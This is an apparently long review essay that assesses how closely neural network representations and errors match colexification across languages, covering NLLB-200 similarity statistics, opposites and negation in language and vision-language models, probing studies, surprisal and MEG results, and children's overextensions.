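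Identical words are another possible explanation, since they give both concepts the same vector. Mathewson therefore repeated the comparison using only languages whose words for the two concepts differ. For HAND and ARM, this would exclude Russian, which uses *ruka* for both, and keep English. The difference between colexified and other pairs hardly changed, with the standardised effect size (explained in the next part) going from 1.43 to 1.41.

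This control shows that the network represents two concepts as more alike even in languages that have separate words for them, if enough other languages use one word for both. Mathewson calls this "latent conceptual colexification". The origin of the pattern is unclear, because NLLB-200 also learned from many languages that do use one word.

Excluding identical words still leaves words that share a part, such as words for BARK that contain the word for TREE, as they often do. Shared parts can raise similarity substantially. In the March version, translations of modern words like *telephone* and *democracy* had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the Swadesh words. The modern words scored higher because they are borrowings with similar spellings in dozens of languages, not because they are more universal.

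### How large is the difference?

Mathewson reports the size of the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. By convention, 0.8 counts as large, so Mathewson's 1.43 suggests a very clear difference, although two groups that far apart would still overlap considerably. The study's other main statistic makes the difference look more modest.

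That statistic is the Mann–Whitney U. To calculate it, we compare every colexified pair with every never-colexified pair and count how often the colexified pair is more similar. U is 492,477 out of 201 × 3,258 = 654,858 comparisons, or 0.75. So if we pick one pair from each group at random, the colexified pair will be more similar about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

If both groups followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, we could convert this probability into d:

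d = √2 × z(0.752) = 1.414 × 0.681 ≈ 0.96

Here z(0.752) is the point on a standard bell curve with 75.2% of the area to its left. A d of 1.43 would correspond to a probability of about 0.84 instead of 0.75.

The two figures can both be correct if the groups have different spreads. Mathewson weights each group's spread by the group's size when calculating d, and the never-colexified pairs outnumber the others by 16 to 1, so the standard deviation in the formula almost entirely reflects their spread. If the colexified pairs vary much more, their extra variation adds little to the standard deviation, and d comes out high. The spread of both groups affects U equally.

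If both groups followed bell curves, the standard deviations would have to be about 0.11 for the colexified pairs and 0.05 for the others to produce both a d of 1.43 and a probability of 0.75. In that case, more than a fifth of the colexified pairs would be less similar than the average never-colexified pair. The real distributions may also be lopsided, since a few extremely close pairs would raise the colexified group's average without raising the probability much.

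The probability of 0.75 is the better guide because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. Under either set of assumptions about spread, a single similarity cut-off would correctly classify around 70% of pairs in a set that was half colexified and half not. Xu and colleagues reached about the same accuracy using people's word associations, although they used other concepts and a lower threshold for colexification. These results don't show that a translation model trained on 200 languages is much better than word associations at identifying colexified pairs.

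The March version reported a d of 0.96, which matches the figure above only by coincidence. It used 1,431 pairs, the number that 54 concepts would form, and found a rank correlation of 0.17. In the revision, d rose by half but the correlation fell to 0.13, so the higher d does not show that the evidence became stronger. The revision is more convincing because of its controls and because it covers all 101 concepts.

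### Are 5,050 pairs really 5,050 pieces of evidence?

The March version puts the probability of such a correlation arising by chance at about two in ten billion. Calculations like this usually assume that the pairs are independent, but every concept appears in 100 of them. If the network's vector for WATER is unusual, all 100 pairs that include WATER will be affected.

This makes the correlation of 0.13 less certain but doesn't bias it. With 5,050 independent pairs, the typical chance error in a correlation would be about 1/√5,050, or 0.014, and 0.13 would be nine times that. If the pairs carried only as much information as 500 independent ones, the error would be about 0.045, and a correlation of 0.13 would still be unlikely to be due to chance. If they carried only as much as 101, the error would be about 0.1, and 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The effective number of independent pairs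 is probably somewhere between 101 and 5,050.

A shuffling test would show whether chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.13. It would keep the network's distances as they are but reassign the 101 vectors to the 101 concepts at random, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. The share of shuffles that reach 0.13 would be a fair estimate of the probability of getting it by chance. Mathewson uses a test of this kind, with 999 shuffles, to compare distances between languages, but reports none for the pairs of concepts.

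### Colexification or just relatedness?

The more serious gap is that Mathewson doesn't control for how related people judge the concepts to be. Languages tend to colexify meanings that people associate, so any network that represents related concepts similarly will place colexified concepts closer together on average, even if it doesn't tend to confuse those pairs in particular.

Comparing pairs within categories only partly deals with this, because some concepts within each of the study's eight categories can be more closely related than others. FIRE, SMOKE and STONE are all natural phenomena, but FIRE is more closely related to SMOKE than to STONE. The correlation of 0.32 could reflect these differences in relatedness.

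A stronger test would use human ratings to predict the network's similarities, then check whether colexification explains any of what remains. It would also compare NLLB-200 with simple text vectors like word2vec, to see whether training on translation adds anything. Until someone does this, the study supports only the conclusion that pairs of concepts that languages often put under one word are closer together in this network than most other pairs, and that identical words and shared broad categories don't fully explain this.

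### Ambiguous labels and other limits

One of several weaknesses Mathewson points out is that the Swadesh list identifies each concept by an English word, and some of those words are ambiguous. *Bark* can be the skin of a tree or the sound a dog makes, and *lie* can mean "recline" or "say something false". *Fly* can be a verb or an insect, and "I saw a fly near the river" strongly suggests the insect, although the concept on the list is the verb.

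These concepts do badly on a basic check of how similar a concept's translations are to one another. In the March version, the average similarity across languages was 0.58, and concepts ranged from 0.12 for LOUSE to 0.91 for NIGHT. BARK and LIE were near the bottom. Mathewson suggests that the English vector blends both meanings while other languages have a word for just one. But English is only one of 135 languages, so this can't explain much of the low similarity by itself. Translators may also have chosen different meanings in different languages, and the companion website mentions translation ambiguity as a possible cause.

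Either way, the average vector for BARK may mix two unrelated concepts. That would tend to hide a real link, such as the one between BARK and SKIN, and it would affect all 100 pairs that include BARK. The companion website suggests controlling for each word's number of dictionary senses when comparing how consistently the network represents different concepts. Repeating the colexification test without the few ambiguous concepts would be a simple way to check whether they affect that result too.

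Similarity scores across languages differed very clearly between bare words and words in a sentence (t = 15.69), although the March version, which reports this test, states that the difference was not significant. The two methods rank the concepts in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. The colexification result also appears with bare words (d = 1.79), so the English sentence did not create it.

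The network's vocabulary of 256,000 word pieces also covers some writing systems better than others, and Mathewson dropped six languages whose vectors were extreme outliers. Of the remaining languages, the 40 with the most training material fit the shared pattern of concepts more closely than the other 95. The averages across languages may therefore be tidier than the network's representations of most individual languages.

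Finally, these results all come from one small network. It has 600 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Meta trained it to imitate a model with 54.5 billion. A larger network might show a weaker pattern because it has more room to keep concepts apart, or a stronger one if its representations of meaning are better. Mathewson names the models with 1.3, 3.3 and 54.5 billion parameters as the next to test.

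### A related test on other networks

Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Aligning Alignments*, compared colexification with vectors from two other sources, fastText and multilingual BERT (a language model that Google trained on text in about a hundred languages). They examined whether words like English *red* and French *rouge* really have the same meaning, and whether colexification and word vectors lead to the same conclusion. Their study is only indirect evidence, because it compares the same concept in two languages instead of two concepts in one network.

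The colexification score measures how much the concepts covered by the two words overlap. In the data, English *rise* covers two concepts, going up in general and the sun coming up. Finnish *nousta* covers both and two more. The words therefore share all of the concepts for *rise* and half of those for *nousta*, and the score is the average, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

The vector score uses a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language and their translations in the other. It measures whether the neighbours closest to the word in the first language are also closest in the second.

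Across 16 languages and 1,016 concepts, the two scores agreed only weakly. The highest correlation was 0.34, with fastText, and the versions based on multilingual BERT did no better. When Karidi and colleagues averaged the scores within 20 areas of meaning, such as kinship and time, the highest correlation rose to 0.65. Words for quantities matched best across languages under both methods. Averaging removes a lot of noise, so the higher correlation isn't surprising.

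The weak agreement may be due more to the colexification score than to the networks. Sixteen languages provide few colexifications, and many concepts share a word with nothing else on the list. Karidi and colleagues also compared both scores with people's ratings of how similar Dutch words are to their English translations. Averaged by area of meaning, the fastText score had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, while the colexification score had only about 0.1. Colexification seems to need far more than sixteen languages to be informative, and Mathewson had the advantage of counts from all of CLICS.

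### Vectors made from colexifications

Researchers can also run the comparison in reverse, starting with colexifications and checking how much they reveal about meaning. In *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings*, Rubehn and List (2025) trained vectors for over 1,000 concepts using only colexifications from 329 language varieties.

They treated the data as a network of concepts, with a link between any two that are colexified. The more language families colexify a pair, the stronger the link. In one of their methods, a program follows links at random and records the concepts it visits. Word2vec then treats each list of visited concepts as a sentence. Concepts with many links to each other, or to the same neighbours, end up with similar vectors.

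Rubehn and List made separate maps for whole-word colexifications and two kinds of partial colexification. In an affix colexification, the whole word for one concept begins or ends the word for the other, as when a word for FOREST starts with the word for TREE. In an overlap colexification, the two words share only a part.

They then compared the vectors with people's judgements. One test used similarity ratings for 538 pairs of concepts, averaged over speakers of 12 languages. Another tested whether the vectors could distinguish pairs that people had linked in an English word association experiment from random pairs, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for the wandering method and for fastText vectors, which come from ordinary text.

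| Source of the vectors | Similarity ratings (rank correlation) | Word associations (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-word colexifications | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Whole-word and affix colexifications | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Text, average of nine languages | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Text, best language | 0.44 (Chinese) | 0.87 (English) |

Colexifications predicted similarity ratings much better than text did, and another way of turning the maps into vectors raised the correlation to 0.72. Most of this information is already in the map, since counting the steps between two concepts, with stronger links treated as shorter, gave a correlation with the ratings of magnitude 0.60.

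Text predicted associations better than whole-word colexifications alone did, but adding partial colexifications removed most of the difference. For example, few languages use one word for both BARK and TREE, so the whole-word map puts them far apart. They were close together once Rubehn and List added affix colexifications. Overlap colexifications also improved predictions of associations, but they made predictions of similarity worse.

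These results don't show that any language model confuses colexified concepts, since the vectors came from the colexifications. But they make the missing control in Mathewson's study more important, because if colexification predicts human similarity ratings this well, a network that captured human similarity would probably appear to track colexification too. Showing that colexification adds anything would require a test that separates it from human similarity.

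Such a test would need carefully chosen ratings, because a rater's language can influence them. Rubehn and List mention that Spanish speakers rated "bank" and "seat" as much more similar than speakers of any other language did. The likely reason is that Spanish *banco* means both "bank" and "bench". Controlling for ratings from a single language could therefore remove part of the effect of colexification along with the effect of relatedness. Averaging over many languages, as Rubehn and List did, reduces this problem.

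A follow-up from October 2026, *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes*, combines colexifications with a text-trained network. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns a short description of each concept into a vector. Another layer then learns to predict each concept's neighbours on walks through the colexification maps, where one such walk is SUCK, DRINK, RIVER, WATER, SOUP.

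The descriptions already contain a lot of information, so the fair comparison is with Sentence-BERT alone. On 888 concepts, training on colexifications raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.49 to 0.57, but accuracy on word associations only rose from 0.81 to 0.82. Colexifications therefore added some information about similarity that the distances in this text-trained network lacked, but hardly any about association. The earlier vectors, which used no text, still did better on similarity, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.72 on the same concepts.

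The combined model can also place concepts that were not in its colexification data about as well as familiar ones. Its correlation with similarity ratings was 0.59 for new concepts and 0.57 for familiar ones. Given a one-line description of an ORC, a creature fieldworkers are unlikely to have asked about, it put the concept among the animals but near PERSON. Because the model's only input for a new concept is the Sentence-BERT vector, these results suggest that a text-trained network can contain information about how concepts relate that the plain cosines between its vectors don't show. The same may be true of NLLB-200.

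## Do networks separate opposites and other close alternatives as languages do?

Concepts that occur in similar contexts should tend to get separate words in a language but similar vectors in a network. Separate words for LEFT and RIGHT are useful because the context seldom shows which one a speaker means. But a network that learns from text should form similar vectors for *left* and *right*, because the two words appear in similar contexts.

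The English vectors that Brochhagen and Boleda used fit this expectation. The cosine similarity is 0.57 for *left* and *right*, 0.47 for *toe* and *finger*, and 0.06 for *toe* and *bird*. Yet languages readily put TOE and FINGER under one word, but not LEFT and RIGHT.

Whole groups of pairs show the same reversal. The table lists the average similarities next to the colexification rates from Brochhagen and Boleda's (2022) *The interaction between cognitive ease and informativeness shapes the lexicons*, a short version of the same study.

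| Relation | Average similarity of the vectors | How often languages use one word |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites (LEFT, RIGHT) | 0.59 | 1.4% |
| Part and whole (TOE, FOOT) | 0.46 | 3.7% |
| One a kind of the other (CALF, CATTLE) | 0.42 | 3.1% |

For pairs with none of these relations, the rate is 0.06%. The similarities in the three groups overlap a good deal. If they followed bell curves, a randomly chosen pair of opposites would be more similar than a randomly chosen part-whole pair about 72% of the time.

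This mismatch may be one reason why text vectors alone predicted colexification worse than people's associations did, either alone or combined with the vectors. Words that can replace each other, such as *car* and *bike*, tend to have similar text vectors. People also associate *car* with *petrol*, which occurs in different contexts, and many common colexifications, such as TREE and WOOD, look more like this pair. Opposites can explain little of the gap, because they are a tiny share of all pairs and people associate them strongly too. The association score is 0.42 for *left* and *right*, compared with 0.41 for *toe* and *finger*.

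### An old problem for word vectors

Researchers have known about this weakness for more than a decade. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates it with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where the words around "hot" and "cold" are the same. A 2016 method called counter-fitting pushes the vectors of opposites apart after training, but it needs a list of known opposites.

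In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) grouped 15 million Turkish words and phrases by meaning. They note that requiring a higher similarity still often fails to keep opposites out of a group of synonyms, so they had to train a separate classifier on 843,000 pairs labelled as synonyms, opposites or members of the same category.

### Close together but separable

As with the toy vectors for *finger* and *toe* earlier, two words can have a high cosine and still be clearly distinct. For opposites, the distinction could be a single number that changes sign. Suppose a network represents *left* as (5, 1) and *right* as (5, −1), where the first number stands for everything the two words share and the second for the side. The cosine between the two vectors is 24/26, or 0.92. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an arrangement like this,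 with LEFT and RIGHT pointing in opposite directions along one axis and ABOVE and BELOW along another. This arrangement is a bit like partial colexification, as in German *Fußgelenk* (ankle) and *Handgelenk* (wrist), which share the word for joint.

Diera and Scherp (2026) compared the two methods in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, opposites and unrelated words from WordNet, plus pairs in which one word is more general than the other. They ran the words through three language models, the largest being Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms from opposites in any of the models, apart from a modest difference at the first stage of the smallest model and a slight one at Llama's last layer. The narrow cone that inflates every cosine may partly explain this.

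Diera and Scherp then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's vectors. They gave it Llama's vectors for sentences like "Consider A and B together", with a pair of words in place of the letters, and trained it to identify the relation between the words. At the best layer, it recognised opposites with 98% accuracy and synonyms with 74%. None of the words in the test pairs had appeared in training, so the probe could not have memorised them.

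This shows that Llama's vectors contain information about opposition that cosines do not capture. But encoding that *hot* and *cold* are opposites is different from encoding which is which. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from spelling, since WordNet's opposites include pairs like *happy* and *unhappy*. Diera and Scherp could change the probe's output by editing the vectors, but they did not test whether Llama's output changed.

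### Negated statements

Negation turns a whole statement into its opposite. Studies of negation are only indirect evidence on this question, because colexification is about words for concepts and *not* can reverse almost anything. But they show whether networks distinguish two inputs that share nearly all their words.

The clearest failures come from CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, and its relatives. These networks represent images and captions as vectors in the same space, so a caption can be matched to an image by cosine similarity. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that such networks give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector. In one test, CLIP had to choose the true description of a photograph from four. It was right 82% of the time when the true description named something in the picture, but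 only 3% of the time when it said that something was absent. Guessing would have given 25%. The networks often picked a sentence saying that a visible object was absent, as if the word *not* were missing.

Language models do respond to *not*, though often too weakly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked whether they preferred a right answer, such as *mammal*, to a wrong one, such as *frog*. The models preferred the right answer 45% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without the negation, they were right at least 91% of the time. Yet adding the negation moved their preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases. Some late parts of the network favoured words merely associated with *amphibian*, and switching those parts off raised accuracy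 on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) also tested newer models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same, so the answer to this question might still be "Madrid". The rate was about 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both of which now have successors. These are odd questions, and a model might treat the *not* as a typing error, so a repeated answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to register the word.

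Yoon and colleagues also looked at cases where the negation worked. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, they subtracted the vector for each plain question from the vector for its negated version. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about, with an average cosine of 0.85 to their mean. Removing this direction from the negated questions restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the direction affects the model's answer.

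### Left and right in pictures

Networks like CLIP also have trouble with left and right. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two captions for a picture, one with the objects swapped, such as "a dog to the left of a sofa" and "a sofa to the left of a dog". CLIP and SigLIP2, a newer network of the same type, were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen3.6, which processes the picture and the text together with a full language model, was right about 75% of the time. Its score fell to 49% when Li and colleagues paired the captions with unrelated images, so its success depended on the pictures.

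The failing networks may still contain the information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten of them on clean photographs of two objects. They isolated the part of each image's vector that depends on left and right by comparing the image with its mirror image:

z⁻ = ½ (z(image) − z(mirror image))

Here z is the network's vector for a whole image. Anything that mirroring leaves unchanged, such as which objects are present, cancels out in z⁻. A probe given z⁻ could tell left from right 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the network.

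The networks' own scores were at chance, between 47% and 51%, when they had to match a caption to either a photograph or its mirror image. The difference between the vectors for a "left" caption and a "right" caption was almost perpendicular to the direction that separates left from right in the images, so comparing captions with images could not distinguish the two sides. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched through a million captions and found wording that worked for only one of the ten networks.

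In other images, the information was missing from the vector itself. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten networks they could barely detect which object was on which side. The vectors seem to have kept the axis and lost the direction along it, much as a language would if it had one word for LEFT and RIGHT and another for ABOVE and BELOW. The networks' vectors for separate image patches still contained the direction, so it was lost only when the networks combined the patches into one vector.

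A wrong answer in these tests is weak evidence that a network confuses LEFT with RIGHT, because mixing up the two objects has the same effect. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Qwen and InternVL series in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* In most of the errors they examined, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about, as if it said both that the cup is left of the plate and that the plate is left of the cup. One of those answers is correct, so the model may be failing to find the objects or to keep track of which one is the reference point. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) identifies a direction in models' vectors that marks which object is being located and which is the reference point, and disrupting it made answers about relative position worse.

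Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a model uses a distinction when it does not. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked this by replacing pictures with a plain grey image. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B; guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with a grey image | Accuracy of a probe |
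|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 82% | 49% | 85% |
| Above and below | 59% | 60% | 94% |
| Front and back | 31% | 45% | 77% |

The probe did best on above and below, the one pair for which the model ignored the picture and mostly answered "above". For front and back, the model did worse with the picture than without it. To be wrong that consistently, it must have distinguished the two and attached the wrong words, so the error does not come from the concepts being too close together.

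These models also blur some pairs that are not opposites, such as ABOVE and FAR, or BELOW and CLOSE. In a photograph of a street, things further away usually appear higher up. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) measures how much vision-language models confuse height with distance as a result.

The best current models make few spatial errors of any kind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, written so that at least one earlier model would get them wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image. That category covers more than swapping left and right, so opposites could account for a much smaller share of the errors.

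### Days of the week

Weekdays are a similar case, with seven alternatives instead of two. Language models tend to arrange them in a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces this to how often the words occur together. If that frequency depends only on how many days apart two weekdays are, the best two-dimensional summary spaces the days evenly around a circle, 360/7 or about 51 degrees apart. Neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.62, and days two steps apart, such as TUESDAY and THURSDAY, have a cosine of −0.22. These figures apply only within the plane of the circle. The complete vectors are more alike because they also include whatever all weekdays have in common.

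*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines how three models use this arrangement by measuring how much the output changes when a vector moves slightly. It finds that the output is more sensitive at points between two days than at the days themselves. A small shift away from TUESDAY therefore has relatively little effect, and most of the change happens on the way to the next day. A model that treats the days as separate categories despite their similarity would be expected to behave this way.

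In an example from *Lost in Time* (2025), GPT-4o had to find the 100th day of the year on a picture of a calendar and answered Tuesday instead of Thursday. This is weak evidence that the model confuses the two days, because the error could have come from misreading the calendar or miscounting.

### Testing for the rise and fall

None of these studies tests whether a network shows the Goldilocks curve. Each covers a few kinds of closely related pairs, while the human curve runs from unrelated pairs like THREE and YES to closely related ones like TUESDAY and THURSDAY.

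A test could reuse Brochhagen and Boleda's method, but measure how much a network confuses two concepts instead of whether a language uses one word for both. The combined relatedness score that worked best for languages is partly based on text vectors, and a text-trained network would match it to some extent automatically, so the test would need relatedness scores that come only from people.

Cosine similarity would be the wrong measure of confusion by itself, since it will probably keep rising and put opposites near the top. The test should also measure mistakes in sentences where the context settles the answer. "She was facing north and turned to face east, so she turned" should lead to *right*, and "He wore the wedding ring on his" should lead to *finger* and not *toe*. For each pair, the confusion would be the share of probability that goes to the wrong word:

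confusion = p(wrong word) / (p(right word) + p(wrong word))

If networks follow the human pattern, this number should be highest for moderately related pairs and lower for opposites and weekdays. If closeness alone determines mistakes, the number should keep rising as pairs get closer.

Networks might follow the human pattern, because what follows *left* in a text often differs from what follows *right*. A model that treated them as the same word would make worse predictions, and training would correct it. Confusing a table knife with other knives would harm its predictions much less. The test sentences would be hard to make comparable, because working out which way someone turned takes more reasoning than knowing where people wear rings. People would need to find the sentences equally easy for every kind of pair, or the test would measure reasoning instead of confusion.

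## Do networks' mistakes fall on the pairs that languages colexify?

French has separate words for hair and feathers, while several unrelated languages use one word for both. If a model trained only on French tended to accept *hair* where a sentence called for *feather*, an ambiguous word could not be the cause. Mistakes on pairs like this are therefore a direct test of whether networks confuse the concepts that languages colexify, unlike mistakes on a word like English *bat*, where the input leaves the meaning open.

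### Pairs that only other languages colexify

In *Grounded conceptual relations without linguistic experience in human MEG*, Gao, Licata and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on pairs of the first kind. The work is a conference abstract, presented as a poster at the 2026 meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language.

They searched CLICS for pairs of concepts that share a word in several unrelated languages but not in the major Indo-European ones. They call such pairs "colexifiable" and give HAIR and FEATHER as an example. They then wrote French sentences with three alternative last words: the expected one, its colexifiable partner, and a control word unrelated in meaning. An English equivalent might be "The bird had lost a feather", with *hair* as the colexifiable ending and *spoon* as the control. People could only partly predict the expected endings, and the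 researchers separately collected ratings of how plausible each version sounded.

Twenty-five native French speakers read the sentences during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. A classifier could use these recordings to distinguish any two of the three kinds of ending better than chance. Brain responses to colexifiable and control words differed most clearly in part of the left hemisphere, between about 600 and 830 milliseconds after the word appeared.

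That is rather late compared with the N400, the best-known brain response to an unexpected word. The N400 occurs between 300 and 500 milliseconds, as Kuperberg, Guo and Hansen (2026) explain in *Neural activity to unexpected words in the N400 time window*, another poster from the same meeting. The readers may have linked hair with feathers automatically, or they may have noticed that the sentence was odd and then tried to make sense of it. The timing fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

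For the language models, Gao and colleagues measured *surprisal*, which is high when a model considers a word unlikely:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the word, given the rest of the sentence. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and each extra bit halves the probability.

They tested 25 models released between 2018 and 2024. The older models gave all three kinds of ending similarly high surprisal. In the newer models, average surprisal was lowest for the expected words, higher for the colexifiable words and highest for the controls. This order was closer to people's plausibility ratings.

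The result fits the idea that networks connect the concepts that languages colexify, but it doesn't show that networks confuse those concepts. Suppose a model gives *feather* a probability of 1/4, *hair* 1/256 and *spoon* 1/4,096. The surprisals are 2, 8 and 12 bits, the same order that Gao and colleagues found. But if the only options were *feather* and *hair*, the model would choose *hair* just one time in 65. The abstract gives the order of the surprisals but not the gaps between them, so the real models could confuse the words much more than this, or even less.

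The brain recordings also suggest that the concepts are connected rather than confused. In half of the participants, responses to colexifiable and control words were the most alike, and responses to expected and control words were the least alike. When "hair" replaced "feather", these participants' brains apparently responded more as they would to "spoon" than to "feather". The newer models fitted this pattern best.

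A bigger problem is that the control words were unrelated to the expected words, whereas hair and feathers are related in many ways. Gao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that relatedness affects both brain responses and surprisal. *Patterns of Closeness and Abstractness in Colexifications* (2023) counts more than 300 languages in CLICS that use one word for MOON and MONTH, but only four that do so for CAT and DOG. Yet after "The kitten grew into a large", *dog* would surely also have lower surprisal than *spoon*. A fairer control for *hair* would be a word that is just as closely related to *feather* but that languages seldom colexify with it, such as *beak*, if CLICS confirmed that the pairing is rare.

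The models were also probably trained on text containing some of these colexifications. The selection excluded only pairs that major Indo-European languages colexify, although the abstract describes the pairs as absent from the training text. Indonesian *bulu* covers feathers, fur and body hair, and a multilingual model from 2024 was probably trained on a good deal of Indonesian. The newer models may have shown the pattern because they were better at language in general, or because they were trained on more languages.

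Gao and colleagues suggest that people learn these relations from experience of the world and that language models can partly recover them from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people and models on about 4,442 concepts. They found that text alone was a poor source of information about how people sense things and physically interact with them. If that holds for hair and feathers, the models are more likely to have linked the two through how people write about them, for instance as things that grow from skin, than through how they look and feel.

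### Children's naming errors

Young children also use words for the wrong things. From about age one to two and a half, a child may call a squirrel *dog* or a balloon *ball*. Psychologists call this overextension. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the example of *quah*, which a child used for a duck, water, other liquids and a coin with an eagle on it.

In *From language development to language evolution*, published in *Science*, Brochhagen, Boleda and colleagues (2023) asked whether these errors follow the same relations as colexifications. They used data on 254 overextensions by English-speaking children, 22,379 cases of colexification from 1,486 languages, and 1,792 historical changes of meaning from 516 languages. One such change is that *mouse* came to mean a computer device as well as an animal.

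For each set, Brochhagen and colleagues added an equal number of random pairs and fitted a statistical model to tell the real pairs from the random ones. The models could use four measures of how two meanings are related: how strongly people associate them, how close they are in a hierarchy of categories, how alike they look, and how similar the feelings they evoke are. The researchers then tested each model on the other two sets, leaving out any pair that occurred in more than one set so that a model could not succeed just because it had been fitted to the same pair. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

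| Model fitted to | Accuracy on children's errors | Accuracy on colexifications | Accuracy on historical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's errors | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Colexifications | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Historical changes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A model built from a few hundred errors by English-speaking children was almost as good at recognising colexifications as a model built from colexifications. It did about as well in a test without any Indo-European languages. As in the studies described earlier, though, the random pairs were mostly easy to reject.

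Despite these accuracies, only 20% of the children's pairs also occur in the data on colexification and historical change. The pair MOON and SUN occurs in both. Children also use one word for BABY and ADULT and for BUS and TRAIN, but languages rarely do. Brochhagen and colleagues suggest that a shared word for these pairs would often be unclear even in context. Children seem to extend words to related concepts with less pressure to be understood, so their errors include pairs that adult languages name separately. A network's errors could differ from colexification in the same way.

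In *A shared foundation of language change*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Greenhill (2023) describes the paper as evidence that a single process produces both children's overextensions and the patterns across languages. Brochhagen and colleagues are more cautious. They think adults probably don't regularly adopt children's errors, and that it is more likely that children and adults draw on the same knowledge of how things are related.

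Children also sometimes overextend a word even though they can tell the concepts apart. A child who can point to the strawberry when asked for it may still call it an apple, because the child has not yet mastered the word "strawberry". A trained language model has a huge vocabulary, so it lacks this reason for overextending words.

The study has one fairly direct result about networks, though it concerns distances rather than mistakes. Brochhagen and colleagues measured how alike two things look by averaging a computer vision network's vectors over many pictures of each thing and comparing the averages. Their best model of colexification used this measure along with association and categories, so distances in the vision network helped predict which meanings share a word, even with people's associations already in the model.

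A second network, trained on a task that did not involve language, gave similar results, so it is unlikely that the first had simply copied the pairings from words in its training data. This is some of the best evidence that a network can arrive at part of the human pattern independently. However, visual similarity contributed less than association did.

### Two meanings in one picture

Most research on networks' errors with meaning concerns ambiguous words in the prompt. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, for example, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium". In 11 of 12 images, it drew both the animal and the wooden bat. Across 17 such prompts, about 80% of the images showed both meanings of the ambiguous word.

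Rassin and colleagues chose these prompts to produce the effect. Most of the words produced only one meaning on their own, and both meanings appeared when the rest of the sentence suggested the second one. A more specific prompt, such as "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium", produced only the animal.

*Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) suggests why this happens in pictures but not in translations. The network's vector for *bat* combines both meanings, and a picture can show both. A French translation has to use one word or the other, so a translation model may choose the wrong meaning but won't normally express both.

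In a broader test, newer image generators were much less likely to show two meanings of a word in the same image. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 ambiguous English words to 11 open models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. They made 50 images per word with each model and had people label them. About 5% of the images showed more than one meaning.

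Kaskov and colleagues used single words, while Rassin and colleagues had used sentences designed to trigger the effect, so the drop from 80% to 5% does not measure progress. Some models may also look better than they are. CogView 4 doubled meanings least often, but it often drew something that matched none of the word's meanings. Model size made no clear difference. The test did not include closed commercial generators.

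Even a high rate of doubling would be weak evidence about colexification. Kaskov and colleagues kept only words with clearly distinct meanings, such as *mole* for the animal and for a mark on the skin. They left out *orange* because a picture of the fruit also shows the colour. But a fruit and its colour are related, so they could share a word in many languages, while the two meanings of a homonym usually share one by accident. The mistakes in this test therefore mostly reflect the history of English spelling.

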